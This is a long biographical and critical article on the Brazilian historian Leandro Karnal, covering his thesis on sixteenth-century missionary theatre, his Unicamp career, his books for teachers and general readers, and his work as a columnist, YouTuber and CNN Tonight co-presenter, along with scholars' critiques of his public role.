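# Leandro Karnal: from Unicamp historian to Brazilian public intellectual

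## Education, research and teaching at Unicamp

Leandro Karnal (born 1 February 1963) is a Brazilian historian of the colonial Americas who became one of the country's best-known lecturers. Most Brazilians who recognise his name probably know him from outside academia, through the nightly television programme CNN Tonight, which he co-presented, or his newspaper column, YouTube channel and paid talks. In *Muito além das virtudes epistêmicas*, an article on historians who address the general public, Nicolazzi (2018) notes that the magazine *Veja* ranked Karnal as the "most pop" historian in Brazil, and describes a Sunday in May 2017 when more than 25,000 people came to hear him in a hall in Rio de Janeiro. By 2025, Dantas had studied his YouTube channel as an example of how historians work online, in *Leandro Karnal, historiador da atualidade*. She was a student on a technical building course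 at a federal institute in Paraíba, in the north-east, and held a federal research scholarship for the project.

Karnal took his doctorate at the University of São Paulo (USP), one of the most prestigious universities in Brazil, and taught at the State University of Campinas (Unicamp). Both are public universities of the state of São Paulo. Brasil de Fato, a Brazilian news outlet, reports that Unicamp has about 35,000 students, awards about 800 doctorates a year, and filed more patents in 2017 than any other institution in the country. Research students at such universities often live on scholarships from public agencies, such as São Paulo state's FAPESP and the federal CNPq and Capes.

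### Training

Karnal comes from São Leopoldo, in the southern Brazilian state of Rio Grande do Sul, and took his first degree there, in history, at Unisinos, a private Jesuit university. He then moved to USP for a doctorate in social history, which he completed in 1994 under the supervision of Janice Theodoro da Silva. IHU (2014), an institute at Unisinos, lists both degrees in its introduction to an interview with him.

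Nicolazzi points out that Karnal took his doctorate at a public university on a scholarship from a public agency. Nicolazzi makes the point somewhat sharply, because Karnal had left this out when he told a convention of cosmetics sellers how personal effort had brought him to where he was.

Karnal's postdoctoral work is less well documented. PUCRS's *Competências profissionais, emocionais e tecnológicas para tempos de mudança*, a handout for an online course at the Catholic university of Rio Grande do Sul, places him at UNAM, the National Autonomous University of Mexico, and at the CNRS, the French national research centre, in Paris. It gives no dates or projects for either stay. The handout is also sales material that presents Karnal as Brazil's most popular thinker, so it is weaker evidence than a university register would be. Still, a historian with his thesis could be expected to spend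 time in Mexico City.

### *Teatro da Fé*

That thesis is titled *Teatro da Fé: Representação Religiosa no Brasil e no México do Século XVI* ("Theatre of Faith: Religious Representation in Sixteenth-Century Brazil and Mexico"), and Karnal published it as a book in 1998. It examines how religion looked and sounded in the two colonies during the first century of European rule. *Representação* means both an image that stands for something and a stage performance, and "theatre" in the title emphasizes the second sense.

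In both places, the theatre often meant actual plays. Jesuits, members of the Catholic Society of Jesus, introduced European drama to Brazil in the sixteenth century. They staged plays in elementary schools, on porches, in the yards in front of churches and in the *aldeamentos*, the mission villages where they gathered Indigenous people. The plays taught doctrine and helped the missionaries get close to people whose languages they were still learning. José de Anchieta, the best known of these Jesuits, wrote a grammar of Tupi, poems, and descriptions of events in the colony. Scholars also credit him with twelve *autos*, or short religious plays. The first, *Pregação Universal*, may date from about 1560, and his most substantial plays came after 1590.

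Missionary drama had a longer history in Mexico, then the core of the Spanish viceroyalty of New Spain. The Franciscans, an older order than the Jesuits, used it there from the beginning of the conquest. The Jesuits came later, and *Las similitudes entre el teatro jesuita y franciscano como método de integración* (Lara Coronado, 2019) compares their teaching plays of 1574 to 1600 with the Franciscan ones.

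Karnal's thesis compares two colonies, whereas that article compares two religious orders within one. Missionaries worked in Brazil and Mexico in the same century and for the same Church, but under different crowns and among very different Indigenous societies. Central Mexico had large cities and a tribute-paying empire, while the Brazilian coast had scattered villages. If missionaries in both places resorted to the same devices, a purely local explanation looks weak, but if a device took hold in only one, the historian has to ask what was special about that place.

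Franciscans led the way in Mexico and Jesuits in Brazil, so a contrast between the colonies could reflect a difference between the orders instead. The later Jesuit plays in New Spain help a little, since they show the same order working under another crown, but by then the Franciscans had been staging plays there for decades.

The pairing also spans two subjects that Brazilian history departments usually teach separately: the country's own past and History of the Americas. Students can therefore learn a good deal about the Jesuits in Brazil and about Cortés without ever connecting them. Karnal specializes in History of the Americas, but half of his thesis is on Brazilian history.

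Historians of these missions depend heavily on what the missionaries wrote, including chronicles, letters to superiors, grammars and the scripts of the plays. This evidence is awkward because a friar who described a crowd moved to tears by a play about the Last Judgment was also reporting on the success of his own work, often to the people who had sent him. Indigenous spectators left far less in writing, so historians can say more about what the missionaries wanted a performance to achieve than about its actual effect. Nicolazzi lists colonial chroniclers, sixteenth-century religious representation, historical sources and the teaching of history among the subjects on which Karnal is properly a specialist. The first two more or less describe his thesis, and anyone writing such a thesis has to face the problem of sources.

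### Other work on the colonial Americas

Two more titles are dated 1998, and each covers one side of the thesis's subject. *A conquista do México* ("The Conquest of Mexico") covers the Spanish side, and *Quando Anchieta chegou ao Brasil* ("When Anchieta Came to Brazil") covers the Portuguese side through the playwright and grammarian Anchieta.

Unicamp then published *Cronistas da América* ("Chroniclers of America") in 2004. The chroniclers are the soldiers, friars and officials who wrote the first accounts of the conquest and the conquered peoples, along with some Indigenous and mixed-descent authors who responded to them. Historians of the period rely on these texts but cannot take them at face value. In the same year, Karnal published *A Escrita da Memória: interpretations and documentary analyses* ("The Writing of Memory") through the cultural institute of a bank, Banco Santos. In 2014,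 IHU chose these two books to represent his published work.

After 2004, few of Karnal's titles concern the sixteenth century. He next published a history of the United States, then a volume on historians and their sources, and later the advice to teachers and the essays on sin, slander and happiness that earned him money and made him well known. He kept some contact with the history of colonial religion. The 2014 interview took place because he was attending an international symposium at Unisinos on the suppression and restoration of the Society of Jesus, though the interviewers asked him about the re-election of President Dilma Rousseff.

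### The Unicamp post

Karnal was a historian of the Americas at Unicamp's Institute of Philosophy and Human Sciences (IFCH). The year he joined is uncertain. *Cronistas da América*, which the university published, suggests a connection by 2004, but a university can publish a book by someone it does not employ. He was a professor there in November 2014.

The clearest measure of Karnal's work with students comes from the state agency FAPESP. *Leandro Karnal*, his page in the agency's online library, listed 20 completed scholarships on 30 August 2025. FAPESP scholarships support students and junior researchers, and an established professor is normally listed as their supervisor. The figure is best read as a rough minimum for the number of people he supervised, because Capes and CNPq also fund students and many students have no scholarship. It does not measure the quality of his supervision.

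Karnal gave a brief glimpse of his work as a supervisor in an interview published in May 2015 (IHU, 2015), where he complained about doctoral students who could not place the *crase*, the grave accent in *à*. The accent marks the merging of the preposition *a* ("to") with the feminine article *a* ("the"), so it cannot stand before *ele* ("he") or a verb. Karnal was finding it in both positions in the work of 30-year-olds. He blamed their schooling, arguing that somebody had failed in the fifth or sixth year and that every later teacher had passed the failure on until it reached him at the top of the pyramid.

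The complaint makes more sense given that, according to IHU, he had spent many years training public school teachers and producing classroom material for them, which is unusual for a specialist in sixteenth-century missions. He also sat on the editorial boards of *Revista Brasileira de História*, one of Brazil's main history journals, and *Revista Poder & Cultura*. A board seat is a modest honour and often involves little work, but it does show that other academic historians regarded him as a peer while his audience outside the university was growing.

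By 2017 Karnal's post at Unicamp also helped promote him as a speaker. In Rio he was introduced over the loudspeakers to those 25,000 people as the most sought-after speaker in Brazil and as a historian and professor at Unicamp. In October of that year, Nicolazzi found that the website selling Karnal's lectures also described his academic career, though the lectures had little to do with it. Nicolazzi argued that a university chair still gave a speaker considerable prestige in Brazil, but he wondered how much longer Karnal would need it.

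### Leaving the university

On 28 October 2019, the news site g1 reported that Karnal was arranging his departure from Unicamp. The headline quoted him calling Unicamp "the university of my life" and mentioning "plans ahead", the only reason for leaving on record in his own words. Neither phrase suggests a quarrel.

It was a bad time for Brazilian universities. Brasil de Fato reported shortfalls of R$330 million at CNPq and R$800 million at Capes, cuts to research scholarships, and a federal programme called Future-se that aimed to increase the private share of university budgets. Karnal spoke about what he planned to do next, so these problems may not explain why he left Unicamp. In July 2020 he was on air with CNN Brasil.

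Karnal probably left Unicamp in 2019, the date usually given. The g1 headline, from two months before the end of that year, describes him as preparing to leave, so the paperwork could conceivably have run into early 2020.

The course handout from PUCRS seems to contradict this. It dates from the pandemic and describes Karnal as both a presenter of CNN Tonight and a professor at Unicamp, which would mean he still held the post in the second half of 2020. More likely, someone copied an old biography and added the television job at the end. The handout lists the Unicamp post and the same two editorial boards in the same order as the biography IHU printed in 2014, and in nearly the same words. It even keeps the tag "(Impresso)", "print", after the name of one journal, a detail typical of academic databases that someone writing new copy for a management course would be unlikely to include. A dated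 news report of his departure is much better evidence than a copied biography.

FAPESP also still lists him at Unicamp because the agency records a researcher's affiliation at the time of their last proposal, which may not be their current one.

### Historian or philosopher

"Historian" is the accurate word for Karnal, whose degrees, post and research were all in history. Journalists and event organisers often present him as a philosopher, and that label has some basis.

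Karnal is partly responsible for this himself. In the Rio lecture, on the question "am I happy?", he drew on Sartre and Epicurus and told the audience that he was taking on "the tedious function of the philosopher". The lecture website offered companies topics that included ethics, evil, hatred, vanity, leadership, strategic planning and relations between judges and court staff, but not colonial chroniclers. Nicolazzi suggests that Karnal may have thought it wrong to charge for the subjects he taught at a public university, or may have judged, reasonably, that few firms would pay to motivate their employees with seventeenth-century chronicles. Either way, someone who knew him only from such events would have had little reason to think of him as a specialist in colonial Mexico.

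PUCRS then reinforced the impression with promotional copy telling its students that Karnal's training "unites cultural history, anthropology and philosophy". This is a fair description of what he reads, since anyone who studies how friars tried to explain the Christian God to speakers of Nahuatl or Tupi needs some anthropology and a fair amount of theology. But it is misleading about his degrees, because *formação*, the Portuguese word for training, is also the ordinary word for a person's formal education. The name of his former institute at Unicamp, which lists "Philosophy" first, probably added to the confusion.

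Historians who write about Karnal use the narrower term "historian". Nicolazzi strongly criticizes the Rio lecture and treats it throughout as the public act of a trained historian. His criticism depends on that training, because a freelance motivational speaker would have no obligations to the profession. Dantas also calls Karnal a historian in both her title and her text, but observes that the image he projects on YouTube has less to do with old documents than with reflections on the present.

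## Books for students, teachers and general readers

In 2001 the São Paulo publisher Contexto published Karnal's *Estados Unidos: a formação da nação* ("The United States: The Formation of the Nation"), a short account of the English colonies in North America and how they became independent. It is a student book, 112 pages long in its fourth edition (2007). Almeida (2013), in *A formação americana comparativamente*, recommended it for introductory courses and admired how much detail Karnal had fitted in. Almeida also noted that Karnal hardly refers to other historians' work or to his own method, and attributed this to the publisher aiming at a popular market. For readers who wanted to go deeper, Almeida suggested several other books.

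### A textbook on the United States

*História dos Estados Unidos* (Karnal, Purdy and colleagues, 2007) covers the country's history from the first settlements to the end of the twentieth century. Contexto commissioned the book from four specialists working in Brazil, who spent two years writing and rewriting it. Karnal wrote the first part, on the colonies and independence. Luiz Estevam Fernandes and Marcus Vinícius de Morais covered the nineteenth century, and Sean Purdy, a Canadian, covered the twentieth. Karnal's part has the same title as his 2001 book and the same argument about colonisation, so he probably reworked the earlier text.

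The introduction suggests which readers Karnal and his colleagues had in mind. To explain why Americans have trouble seeing other cultures, they use the scene in *Pulp Fiction* in which John Travolta's character marvels at what Europeans call a Quarter Pounder. For him the name and the burger are one thing, so a foreign name is a mistake. They also tease Brazilians, saying that nobody complains that Nepal thinks only about itself, and that people who say this about the United States are partly sorry that Americans haven't noticed them.

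Karnal opens his own part with a question: why are they so rich, when we are not? The usual answer in Brazilian schoolbooks distinguishes *colônias de povoamento* (settlement colonies) from *colônias de exploração* (colonies of exploitation). In this account, devout and educated English families crossed the Atlantic to stay, while Portugal and Spain sent adventurers to take what they could and go home. Karnal finds this as fanciful as "manifest destiny", the nineteenth-century American belief that God had destined the United States for success. In both theories, a country's founding largely decides its fate, whatever people do afterwards.

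Karnal first discusses two alternatives. Vianna Moog, a Brazilian writer of the 1950s, rejected race as an explanation and pointed to geography and religion. North America had vast plains and navigable rivers, whereas Brazil had a mountain range behind the coast and rivers full of waterfalls. Calvinists approved of work and saving, while Catholics distrusted profit. Richard Morse, an American, held that Latin America developed as it did through political choices, not by accident or incompetence. Karnal thinks parts of Moog's argument are dated, and he warns that Morse's "choice" makes sense only when applied to the people who lived there, not to the continent itself.

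Karnal himself argues that Spain and Portugal were the better organised colonisers. In the seventeenth century, Spanish America already had universities, bishoprics and several generations of writers and artists. The English colonies on the coast were then small, scattered villages, short of food and under attack from Indigenous people. After a century of colonisation, the Iberian colonies had more towns, trade and inhabitants than the English ones. Colonists spent three centuries building and altering Mexico City's cathedral, which Karnal takes as evidence that they did not only want to get rich and leave. He adds that they were not all scoundrels, since one of the first Franciscans in Mexico was a relative of the emperor.

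On greed, Karnal imagines a seventeenth-century Bostonian who finds a heap of gold in his garden and leaves it there, explaining that he is a settlement colonist. When Americans did find gold, in California and Alaska, they behaved much like the Catholics of Minas Gerais, the Brazilian mining region.

Karnal starts his explanation of the English colonies in England. The wars of the fifteenth century weakened the nobles and made merchants want a strong king. Henry VIII's break with Rome removed the Church as a check on royal power. Enclosure of land, poverty and religious persecution later drove people across the Atlantic, but the Crown had no consistent plan for their settlements. The thirteen colonies therefore developed without close supervision. When the Crown finally tried to impose it, in what Karnal describes as a belated attempt to imitate Lisbon, they revolted.

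This refutes the schoolbook version, but it explains why the United States became independent early better than it explains why the country became rich, which was the question. If Mexico was well ahead of Massachusetts in 1650, something later reversed the order, and loose royal control can be only part of the reason. Another version of the settlement theory doesn't depend on motives, so the joke about the gold doesn't refute it. A colony of sugar estates worked by enslaved people will probably develop differently from a colony of family farms, whatever the settlers intended. The contrast between the northern and southern English colonies, which Karnal covers in separate sections, would be a good test of this version.

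Karnal ends the argument with advice from his former supervisor, Janice Theodoro da Silva, about Iberian colonisation: "distrust the enterprise and savour the epic".

Sarzenski (2018) summarised the book in *História dos Estados Unidos* while he was a sergeant on the communications course at the army's training centre for reserve officers in Porto Alegre.

### Advice to new teachers

Contexto also published Karnal's books for teachers. *História na sala de aula* ("History in the Classroom"), subtitled "Concepts, Practices and Proposals", came out in 2003. *Conversas com um jovem professor* ("Conversations with a Young Teacher") followed in 2012 and is for a wider readership, since most of its advice applies equally well to teachers of other subjects.

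Vogt, who reviewed the second book while taking a doctorate in history, begins by complaining that almost nothing in a degree course prepares anyone for the first day in front of a class. Karnal, with 30 years of teaching experience, tries to fill that gap. He offers beginners practical advice on teaching and leaves the overall design of education to others.

Some of the advice is about the teacher's own condition. A bad night, an unpaid bill or a headache can ruin a lesson, so teachers should notice what state they are in before they open the door. They should make a short plan and know where the lesson is meant to end up. Huge plans mostly go unused, and then teachers conclude that planning is pointless. New teachers should say little in the staff room until they know their colleagues.

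Karnal is sceptical about creativity and technology, which schools tend to prescribe for bored pupils. An inventive lesson can fix something in the memory because it stirs emotion, but it takes far more work than an ordinary one, and nobody can teach that way every day. A plain lecture is usually enough. Slides help only if the teacher gets the class to examine the pictures, and a teacher who uses them just to illustrate his talk wastes most of their value.

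Oliveira (2015), in *Conversas com um jovem professor*, lists the five mistakes to which Karnal gives a whole chapter: misusing authority, misusing assessment, losing patience with difficult pupils, competing, and giving up on someone. Karnal argues firmly against giving up on anyone, writing that the problem pupil needs the teacher and the brilliant one doesn't. He also says that teachers should see the bad behaviour as the problem, not the pupil, just as doctors treat the disease as the problem and never the patient.

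Karnal is at his best when writing about exams. He admits that teachers sometimes enjoy exam day because it is their turn to be calm while the class suffers, and that they pass off a difficult paper as rigour when it is really revenge. He prefers questions that make pupils use what they have learned to ones that test memory. He tells of a colleague who taught writing and gave a girl seven out of ten. When she asked why, he said she had the face of a seven. Karnal reports that the other teachers agreed she did, but he objects that this is not a valid criterion.

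Karnal includes his own bad behaviour, such as a cutting remark to a pupil that left him feeling he had won, and the faces he pulled over a name on the register. He leaves the subject of discipline to his sister Rose Karnal, who had spent more than 30 years in schools. Vogt guesses that he did so because trouble in class is more common in schools than at universities. Rose Karnal prepares more activities than the week requires, so that she never has to invent one on the spot.

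Both reviewers liked the book and read it partly as teachers. Neither offers evidence that following the advice improves teaching, and Karnal doesn't claim to have any. He says that no solution works for everyone. Still, unlike much educational theory, most of the advice is something a beginner could try within a week at no cost.

### An essay on hatred

From 2014 Karnal published mostly for general readers. *Pecar e perdoar* ("To Sin and to Forgive") deals with God and humanity in history, and *A detração* ("Detraction", 2016) is a short essay on speaking ill of others. In 2017, at the height of Brazil's political polarisation, LeYa published *Todos contra todos: o ódio nosso de cada dia* ("All Against All: Our Daily Hatred"). The headline of Folha de S.Paulo's *Leandro Karnal exposes violent roots of Brazilian society*, from November that year, fits this book, but the newspaper still introduced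 him first as author of the two books on the United States.

Karnal disputes the idea that Brazilians are a peaceful people. Brazil has no earthquakes or religious massacres, and Brazilians like to think it has no hatred either. Gomes (2021), in *Resenha da obra Todos contra todos*, follows the argument chapter by chapter. Karnal holds that Brazilians tolerate violence when its victims are Black, poor, gay or transgender, and that it makes headlines when it reaches the rich. He thinks Brazilians have filtered their past in the same way, playing down open violence from the time of Zumbi, the seventeenth-century leader of a community of escaped slaves, to the military dictatorship that ended in 1985.

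He then argues that the cause is fear. In the central passage, which Martins quotes in *A natureza humana*, Karnal writes that racism grows with fear and ignorance, and hatred grows with personal insecurity. Life brings failure and loneliness, and it is easier to blame someone else. Misogyny follows the same pattern. Men who fear losing their position attack feminism more fiercely as it gains ground, and effeminate gay men suffer more than others because the attack is really aimed at the feminine. One of Karnal's examples is the uproar in 2015 when Enem, the national school-leaving exam, included Simone de Beauvoir's sentence about becoming a woman.

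Karnal blames technology for violence and hatred less than a reader might expect. He argues that Napoleon's armies slaughtered enormous numbers of people by hand, and that the bomb dropped on Hiroshima made killing more efficient without requiring any more hatred. Similarly, in his view, the internet merely exposes hatred that already existed. A century ago, writing and publishing a racist book would have taken months, while a racist post now takes a moment.

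Karnal proposes two remedies for hatred, coercion and consensus, to be used together. Coercion means laws that stop displays of hatred whatever the motive. Consensus means understanding where hatred comes from and agreeing to reduce it, above all by no longer teaching it to children, who absorb it from adults they love and trust. He also finds some use for hatred, because a person who asks why he hates somebody may learn what he needs to change in himself.

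The title is the weakest part of this book. Karnal took it from Thomas Hobbes, the seventeenth-century English philosopher, who described life without a common power as a war of all against all. But that doesn't fit Karnal's best chapter. If Brazilians accept violence against some groups and are outraged when it affects others, the war has sides, and most of the dead are on one of them. This kind of violence also doesn't need much hatred. A slave owner could act from greed, and an editor can leave a killing in a poor suburb off the front page out of indifference. Fear is a better explanation for the man who shouts at strangers online than for the slave owner or the editor.

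A second difficulty is that Karnal says hatred has always been part of human beings, but also that people have to learn to hate. He probably means that the capacity is inborn and the targets are taught, which would reconcile the two claims but weaken his defence of the internet. If children pick up hatred by hearing it, a medium that lets them hear far more of it should produce more haters, not simply reveal the ones who were there before. It is therefore hard to see how his remedy and his view of the internet can both fully hold.

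Neither reviewer challenges him on this. Martins, a geographer, makes the difficulty worse by accepting that hatred is part of human nature and then concluding that education should eradicate it. Gomes, an English teacher, praises the book's methodological rigour without giving an example, but his praise for its plain language is more persuasive.

Karnal returned to the subject in *Preconceito* ("Prejudice"; Karnal and Fernandes, 2023), written with Luiz Estevam de Oliveira Fernandes, one of his partners on the 2007 textbook. Companhia das Letras published it with a preface by Djamila Ribeiro. The five chapters deal with misogyny, sexuality and gender identity, xenophobia, racism and eugenics, and the ideal of the fit and efficient body. Misogyny comes first, as "the first of the prejudices", though the chapter on sexuality is the longest. *Preconceito* is much longer than *Todos contra todos*,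 which has 144 pages, and its sources are much easier to trace. It has about 40 pages of notes and bibliography, and the publisher credits a fact-checker.

### Dialogues and shorter pieces

Many of Karnal's later books are conversations. In 2016 he published *Felicidade ou morte* ("Happiness or Death") with Clóvis de Barros Filho, and a volume on ethics and democracy with Gilberto Dimenstein, Luiz Felipe Pondé and Mario Sergio Cortella. By June 2026 the publisher Record was selling two more. In one of them, *A humanidade em busca de si* ("Humanity in Search of Itself"), Karnal and Marcelo Gleiser discuss truth, justice and what makes people human. Gleiser invited Karnal to join him for the second volume of a series.

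The other is *O dilema das galinhas felizes* ("The Dilemma of the Happy Hens"), with Gustavo Arns. The title comes from supermarket egg boxes that advertise happy hens. Writing as if exchanging text messages, Karnal and Arns ask whether the duty to be happy is making people ill, and combine philosophy and history with positive psychology and neuroscience. They argue that happiness is a continuing process with room for pain and loss.

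Nicolazzi's 2018 objection to Karnal's lecture on happiness in Rio is also relevant to these books. Karnal criticised individualism in the lecture, but the remedy he offered his audience of salespeople was to pay closer attention to their customers. He finished by praising personal merit and no longer discussed wider society. Record's description of the hens book is similar, in that the publisher complains that happiness has become a product and then invites readers to take charge of their own journey. Karnal may be more careful in the book itself. But a critic who thinks modern life makes people unhappy might be expected to discuss modern life as well as how to bear it.

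Two other recent books collect short pieces, according to descriptions by the bookseller BookBeat. *A coragem da esperança* ("The Courage of Hope") gathers a selection of Karnal's newspaper columns and some unpublished ones, on hope, change and routine during a humanitarian crisis. *Para pensar e escrever melhor* ("To Think and Write Better") contains brief texts on the resources of language, in which Karnal appears as a teacher, the word BookBeat says he likes best for himself.

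Record also sells an edition of the *Meditations* of Marcus Aurelius, the Roman emperor and Stoic philosopher, with a preface by Karnal. He asks there why people quote Marcus Aurelius so often online, where they flick from one video to the next, which is more or less the opposite of meditating.

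## Newspaper column, television and YouTube

Karnal was commenting on public affairs long before he had a television programme. IHU Unisinos was asking him about Brazilian politics in November 2014. According to Nicolazzi, the announcer at his Rio lecture in May 2017 told the crowd that he took part in radio and television programmes on the country's main broadcasters. The announcer named no programmes and was promoting him, so this is better evidence of guest appearances than of a regular post. *Veja* called him "pop", as did *Época* in June 2017, and in November 2019 *Superinteressante* presented him as a historian turned guru of pop philosophy.

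Karnal also writes a column for the São Paulo daily *O Estado de S. Paulo*, known as *Estadão*. He probably began it around 2016. The columns he collected in *A coragem da esperança* cover themes that a columnist who wasn't a historian might also choose.

### *Prazer, Karnal*

His YouTube channel, *Prazer, Karnal* ("Pleased to meet you, Karnal"), probably dates from 2018, the year Dantas gives. She studied the channel through netnography, which adapts anthropological fieldwork to online communities. She went through the videos and noted their subjects, how often Karnal posted, where he filmed and what he wore.

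Dantas found that Karnal posts most regularly around controversies, political debates, religious holidays and book launches. He often takes up contentious subjects to inform viewers and give them his own critical view. The production has become more professional over the years, with better editing, a standard opening and catchphrases that regular viewers recognise.

During the pandemic Karnal posted much more often and on a wider range of subjects, and Dantas thinks this did a lot to increase his subscribers. That is plausible, but the effect is hard to separate from others, because people were stuck at home with their screens in 2020 and from July Karnal was also on television four nights a week.

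Dantas worries that YouTube pushes video creators away from their original subject. She quotes the philosopher Renato Janine Ribeiro, who wrote in 2006 that the media intellectual's sin is haste, not vanity. Karnal's schedule fits this description quite well. Someone who comments on a controversy has to do it while people still care, without the years a historian can spend on a set of sixteenth-century plays.

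### CNN Tonight

CNN Brasil, a Brazilian company that uses the American network's name under licence, went on air on 15 March 2020. Its founders were Rubens Menin, who owned the country's largest construction firm, and Douglas Tavolaro, a former news executive at the broadcaster Record. Some people expected the new channel to support President Jair Bolsonaro because Record's owner did. Tavolaro promised impartiality and a range of opinions.

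For nine months before its launch, the channel communicated with the public only through social media. *Telejornalismo e redes sociais digitais* (Garcia, 2020), an undergraduate journalism thesis at the Federal University of Rio Grande do Sul (UFRGS), describes posts that included childhood photographs of the presenters, a surprise birthday party for one of them, and a question about which microphone followers preferred.

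CNN Tonight started on Monday 13 July 2020. In an article CNN Brasil published that day, Karnal predicted that the programme would be a landmark, and critics reviewed the first episode on the 14th. Bloomberg Línea's *Gabriela Prioli* (2022), a short profile of one of his co-presenters, dates her start on the programme to June, a few weeks too early.

The programme was a recorded talk show, broadcast from Monday to Thursday at 10.30 p.m. and repeated after midnight. CNN Brasil said on its website that a serious subject need not be boring. In each episode, the presenters discussed a single theme, such as memes, childhood or time management, with guests in the studio or on video calls. Recorded interviews and comic sketches were shown between the discussions.

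Mari Palma, a journalist, ran the programme. She read the script, introduced the guests and announced the breaks, which left the other two free to talk. She had become popular at TV Globo for her one-minute news bulletins and amusing T-shirts. Gabriela Prioli, a lawyer, covered politics and often brought in research. She had resigned from an earlier CNN Brasil debate programme after its moderator kept interrupting her, and online support for her helped persuade the channel to bring her back. In August Rita Wu, an architect, joined for part of some episodes to talk about technology.

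Karnal usually supplied the history. In the episode on memes he explained how humour had changed over time and used *Vidas Secas*, Graciliano Ramos's novel about a family fleeing drought, to discuss stereotypes of north-easterners with Carlinhos Maia, a YouTuber from the region. In the episode on time he recommended a fairly demanding text to late-night viewers, the eleventh book of Augustine's *Confessions*.

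The first reviews of CNN Tonight were poor. Mauricio Stycer, a critic at the news portal UOL, called the opening episode, on the importance of dialogue, a pseudo-academic colloquium and an invitation to sleep. His colleague Chico Barney found it so didactic that it reminded him of *Castelo Rá-Tim-Bum*, an educational series for children. Another UOL columnist, Ricardo Feltrin, reported that the rival news bulletin on GloboNews scored 0.73 points in São Paulo that Monday, nearly six times as much as CNN Tonight. The bulletin had gained viewers during the lockdown, so it was hard to compete with, and these figures cover only the first night.

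It is uncertain when Karnal left. Wikipedia's article *CNN Brazil* still had all three presenters on its staff list in October 2021. A May 2023 version included Palma and Wu but neither Karnal nor Prioli, so he had probably left by then, although volunteers maintain these lists and may be slow to update them. Bloomberg Línea still described Prioli as one of the programme's hosts in September 2022.

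### The UFRGS study

Garcia wanted to know whether CNN Brasil was adapting the language of television news to people who spend much of their time on social media. She first planned to study the channel's Facebook posts, but the pandemic delayed her degree, and by then there was a programme she could study instead.

She analysed ten episodes, broadcast between 17 August and 2 September 2020. CNN Brasil did not keep them on its website, so she used copies from an unrelated YouTube channel called Tech News. The first four, on memes, kindness, conspiracy theories and socialising, served as a trial. The other six covered new forms of work, childhood, astrology, *lugar de fala* (the idea that a person's social position affects how they can speak about a subject), time management and body language.

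She used content analysis, which sorts material into categories. She recorded details such as guests, breaks and images taken from the internet, and arrived at 11 categories: humour, historical references, scientific grounding, interactivity, personal disclosure, informality, culture, opinion, explanation, social criticism and topicality. Nine of them appeared in every episode. Historical references, which were mostly Karnal's job, had a distinct place in eight episodes.

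Garcia concluded that the programme adapted its language to social media. She linked six of the categories to online behaviour: humour, interactivity, personal disclosure, informality, opinion and social criticism. The evidence is most concrete for interactivity. Between two and four times an episode, the programme invited viewers to visit its Instagram page or post under its hashtag on Twitter, and it always set aside time to read their messages. Children sent in videos asking the presenters about their own childhoods. One viewer, Sérgio Ribeiro, appeared on the programme because pictures of his CNN Tonight-themed birthday party had attracted attention online.

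The choice of presenters also supports her conclusion. On 23 October 2020, Karnal had 3.2 million followers on Instagram, Palma and Prioli had 1.6 million each, and the programme's own account had 125,000. CNN Brasil presumably hoped that some of Karnal's followers would watch him on pay television.

Garcia also checked the programme against 12 purposes of journalism set out by the researcher Gisele Reginato. She found ten, including explaining the contemporary world and presenting a range of views. She did not find investigating or holding power to account, but thought their absence unsurprising in a talk show. She concluded that CNN Tonight still counted as journalism, though it might one day become pure entertainment.

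Garcia's finding about style is convincing, but she also claims that the format is effective at reaching people who divide their time between social media and television. The ten recordings cannot support that claim, because they contain no information about who was watching. She chose the programme because it seemed to fit her hypothesis, and did not compare it with an ordinary news bulletin.

Some of the categories are also generous. The astrology episode counts as scientifically grounded because it included a professor of astronomy, but it also included two astrologers, the director of a school of astrology, and comic sketches about how each zodiac sign watches CNN Tonight. Karnal himself said he found astrology very appealing as a way of thinking about oneself, close to literature, but that presenting it as science insulted both psychology and astronomy.

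### Three kinds of freedom

Karnal works under different constraints in his newspaper column, on television and on YouTube. In the newspaper he writes alone and can finish an argument without interruption. A good column can also be republished in a book. He had much less control on CNN Tonight, where he shared the hour with two colleagues and several guests. The theme could also be one outside his expertise as a historian of colonial missions, such as body language. But the guests could bring knowledge he lacked. In the episode on *lugar de fala*, Karnal criticised the fact that most people who have narrated history were straight white men, and the philosopher Djamila Ribeiro and the comedian Yuri Marçal, both Black, discussed the idea from their own position.

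On YouTube, Karnal can choose his subjects and when to publish without anyone else's approval, and he can promote his books. The channel gives him more freedom than the newspaper column or television, but it is probably also the easiest of the three to misuse, because he has neither an editor nor a colleague like Prioli beside him. The television programme may have been the best place for him to work as a historian, because his colleagues expected him to provide the history.

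### The critics and Karnal's defence

Nicolazzi makes the most developed scholarly criticism of Karnal as a public figure. He compares the 2017 lecture to cosmetics sellers in Rio with one Karnal gave in May 2015 to history postgraduates at the Federal University of Uberlândia. In Uberlândia, Karnal opened with Marx and ridiculed entrepreneurship and self-help as two of the great "theologies" of the twentieth century. He told the students that anyone without a compulsion to read should sell Avon, which paid well and required no reading beyond the catalogue. The sellers he advised in Rio two years later did much the same job for a similar company.

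Nicolazzi argues that the audience shaped the speaker in both lectures, and he does not treat either lecture as morally better. The salespeople wanted encouragement, the postgraduates wanted someone to question their discipline, and Karnal gave each group what it wanted. Nicolazzi connects this with Pierre Dardot and Christian Laval, two French writers who argue that neoliberal societies teach people to run their own lives like businesses. On this view, the market rewards Karnal's flexibility, and the two lectures fit the same pattern even though they contradict each other.

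Two lectures are a small sample, and every competent teacher adjusts to the room. That is harmless when only the examples change, but more serious when the conclusions do, and CNN Tonight is another case. In Rio, Karnal told the salespeople that luck is "the name the layabout gives to the effort he didn't make". In August 2020, in the episode on *lugar de fala*, he said that talk of meritocracy serves to hide white privilege, and that he could compare his own merit only with that of people who had studied in the same conditions. Everyone in the discussion agreed with him. He may have changed his mind in three years, but the pattern is the one Nicolazzi described. The remarks about astrology are slight evidence against it, because the programme chose the subject in response to rising public interest, and many viewers would have preferred a kinder verdict.

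In the Uberlândia lecture, Karnal had argued that historians should think about general readers and write in a way that gives pleasure. He cited the French historian Marc Bloch, who defended the playful side of history. He contrasted the accessible books of Laurentino Gomes, a bestselling writer on Brazilian history, with a conference session at which eight specialists on slavery talk only to each other in ugly academic prose. But he also condemned another popular author, Leandro Narloch, as a dishonest opportunist, and said that historians could not be part of the logic of the market.

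Nicolazzi replies in a footnote to the joke about the eight specialists. In June 2017 the Brazilian Academy of Letters gave João José Reis, a historian of slavery, its Machado de Assis prize for a lifetime's work.

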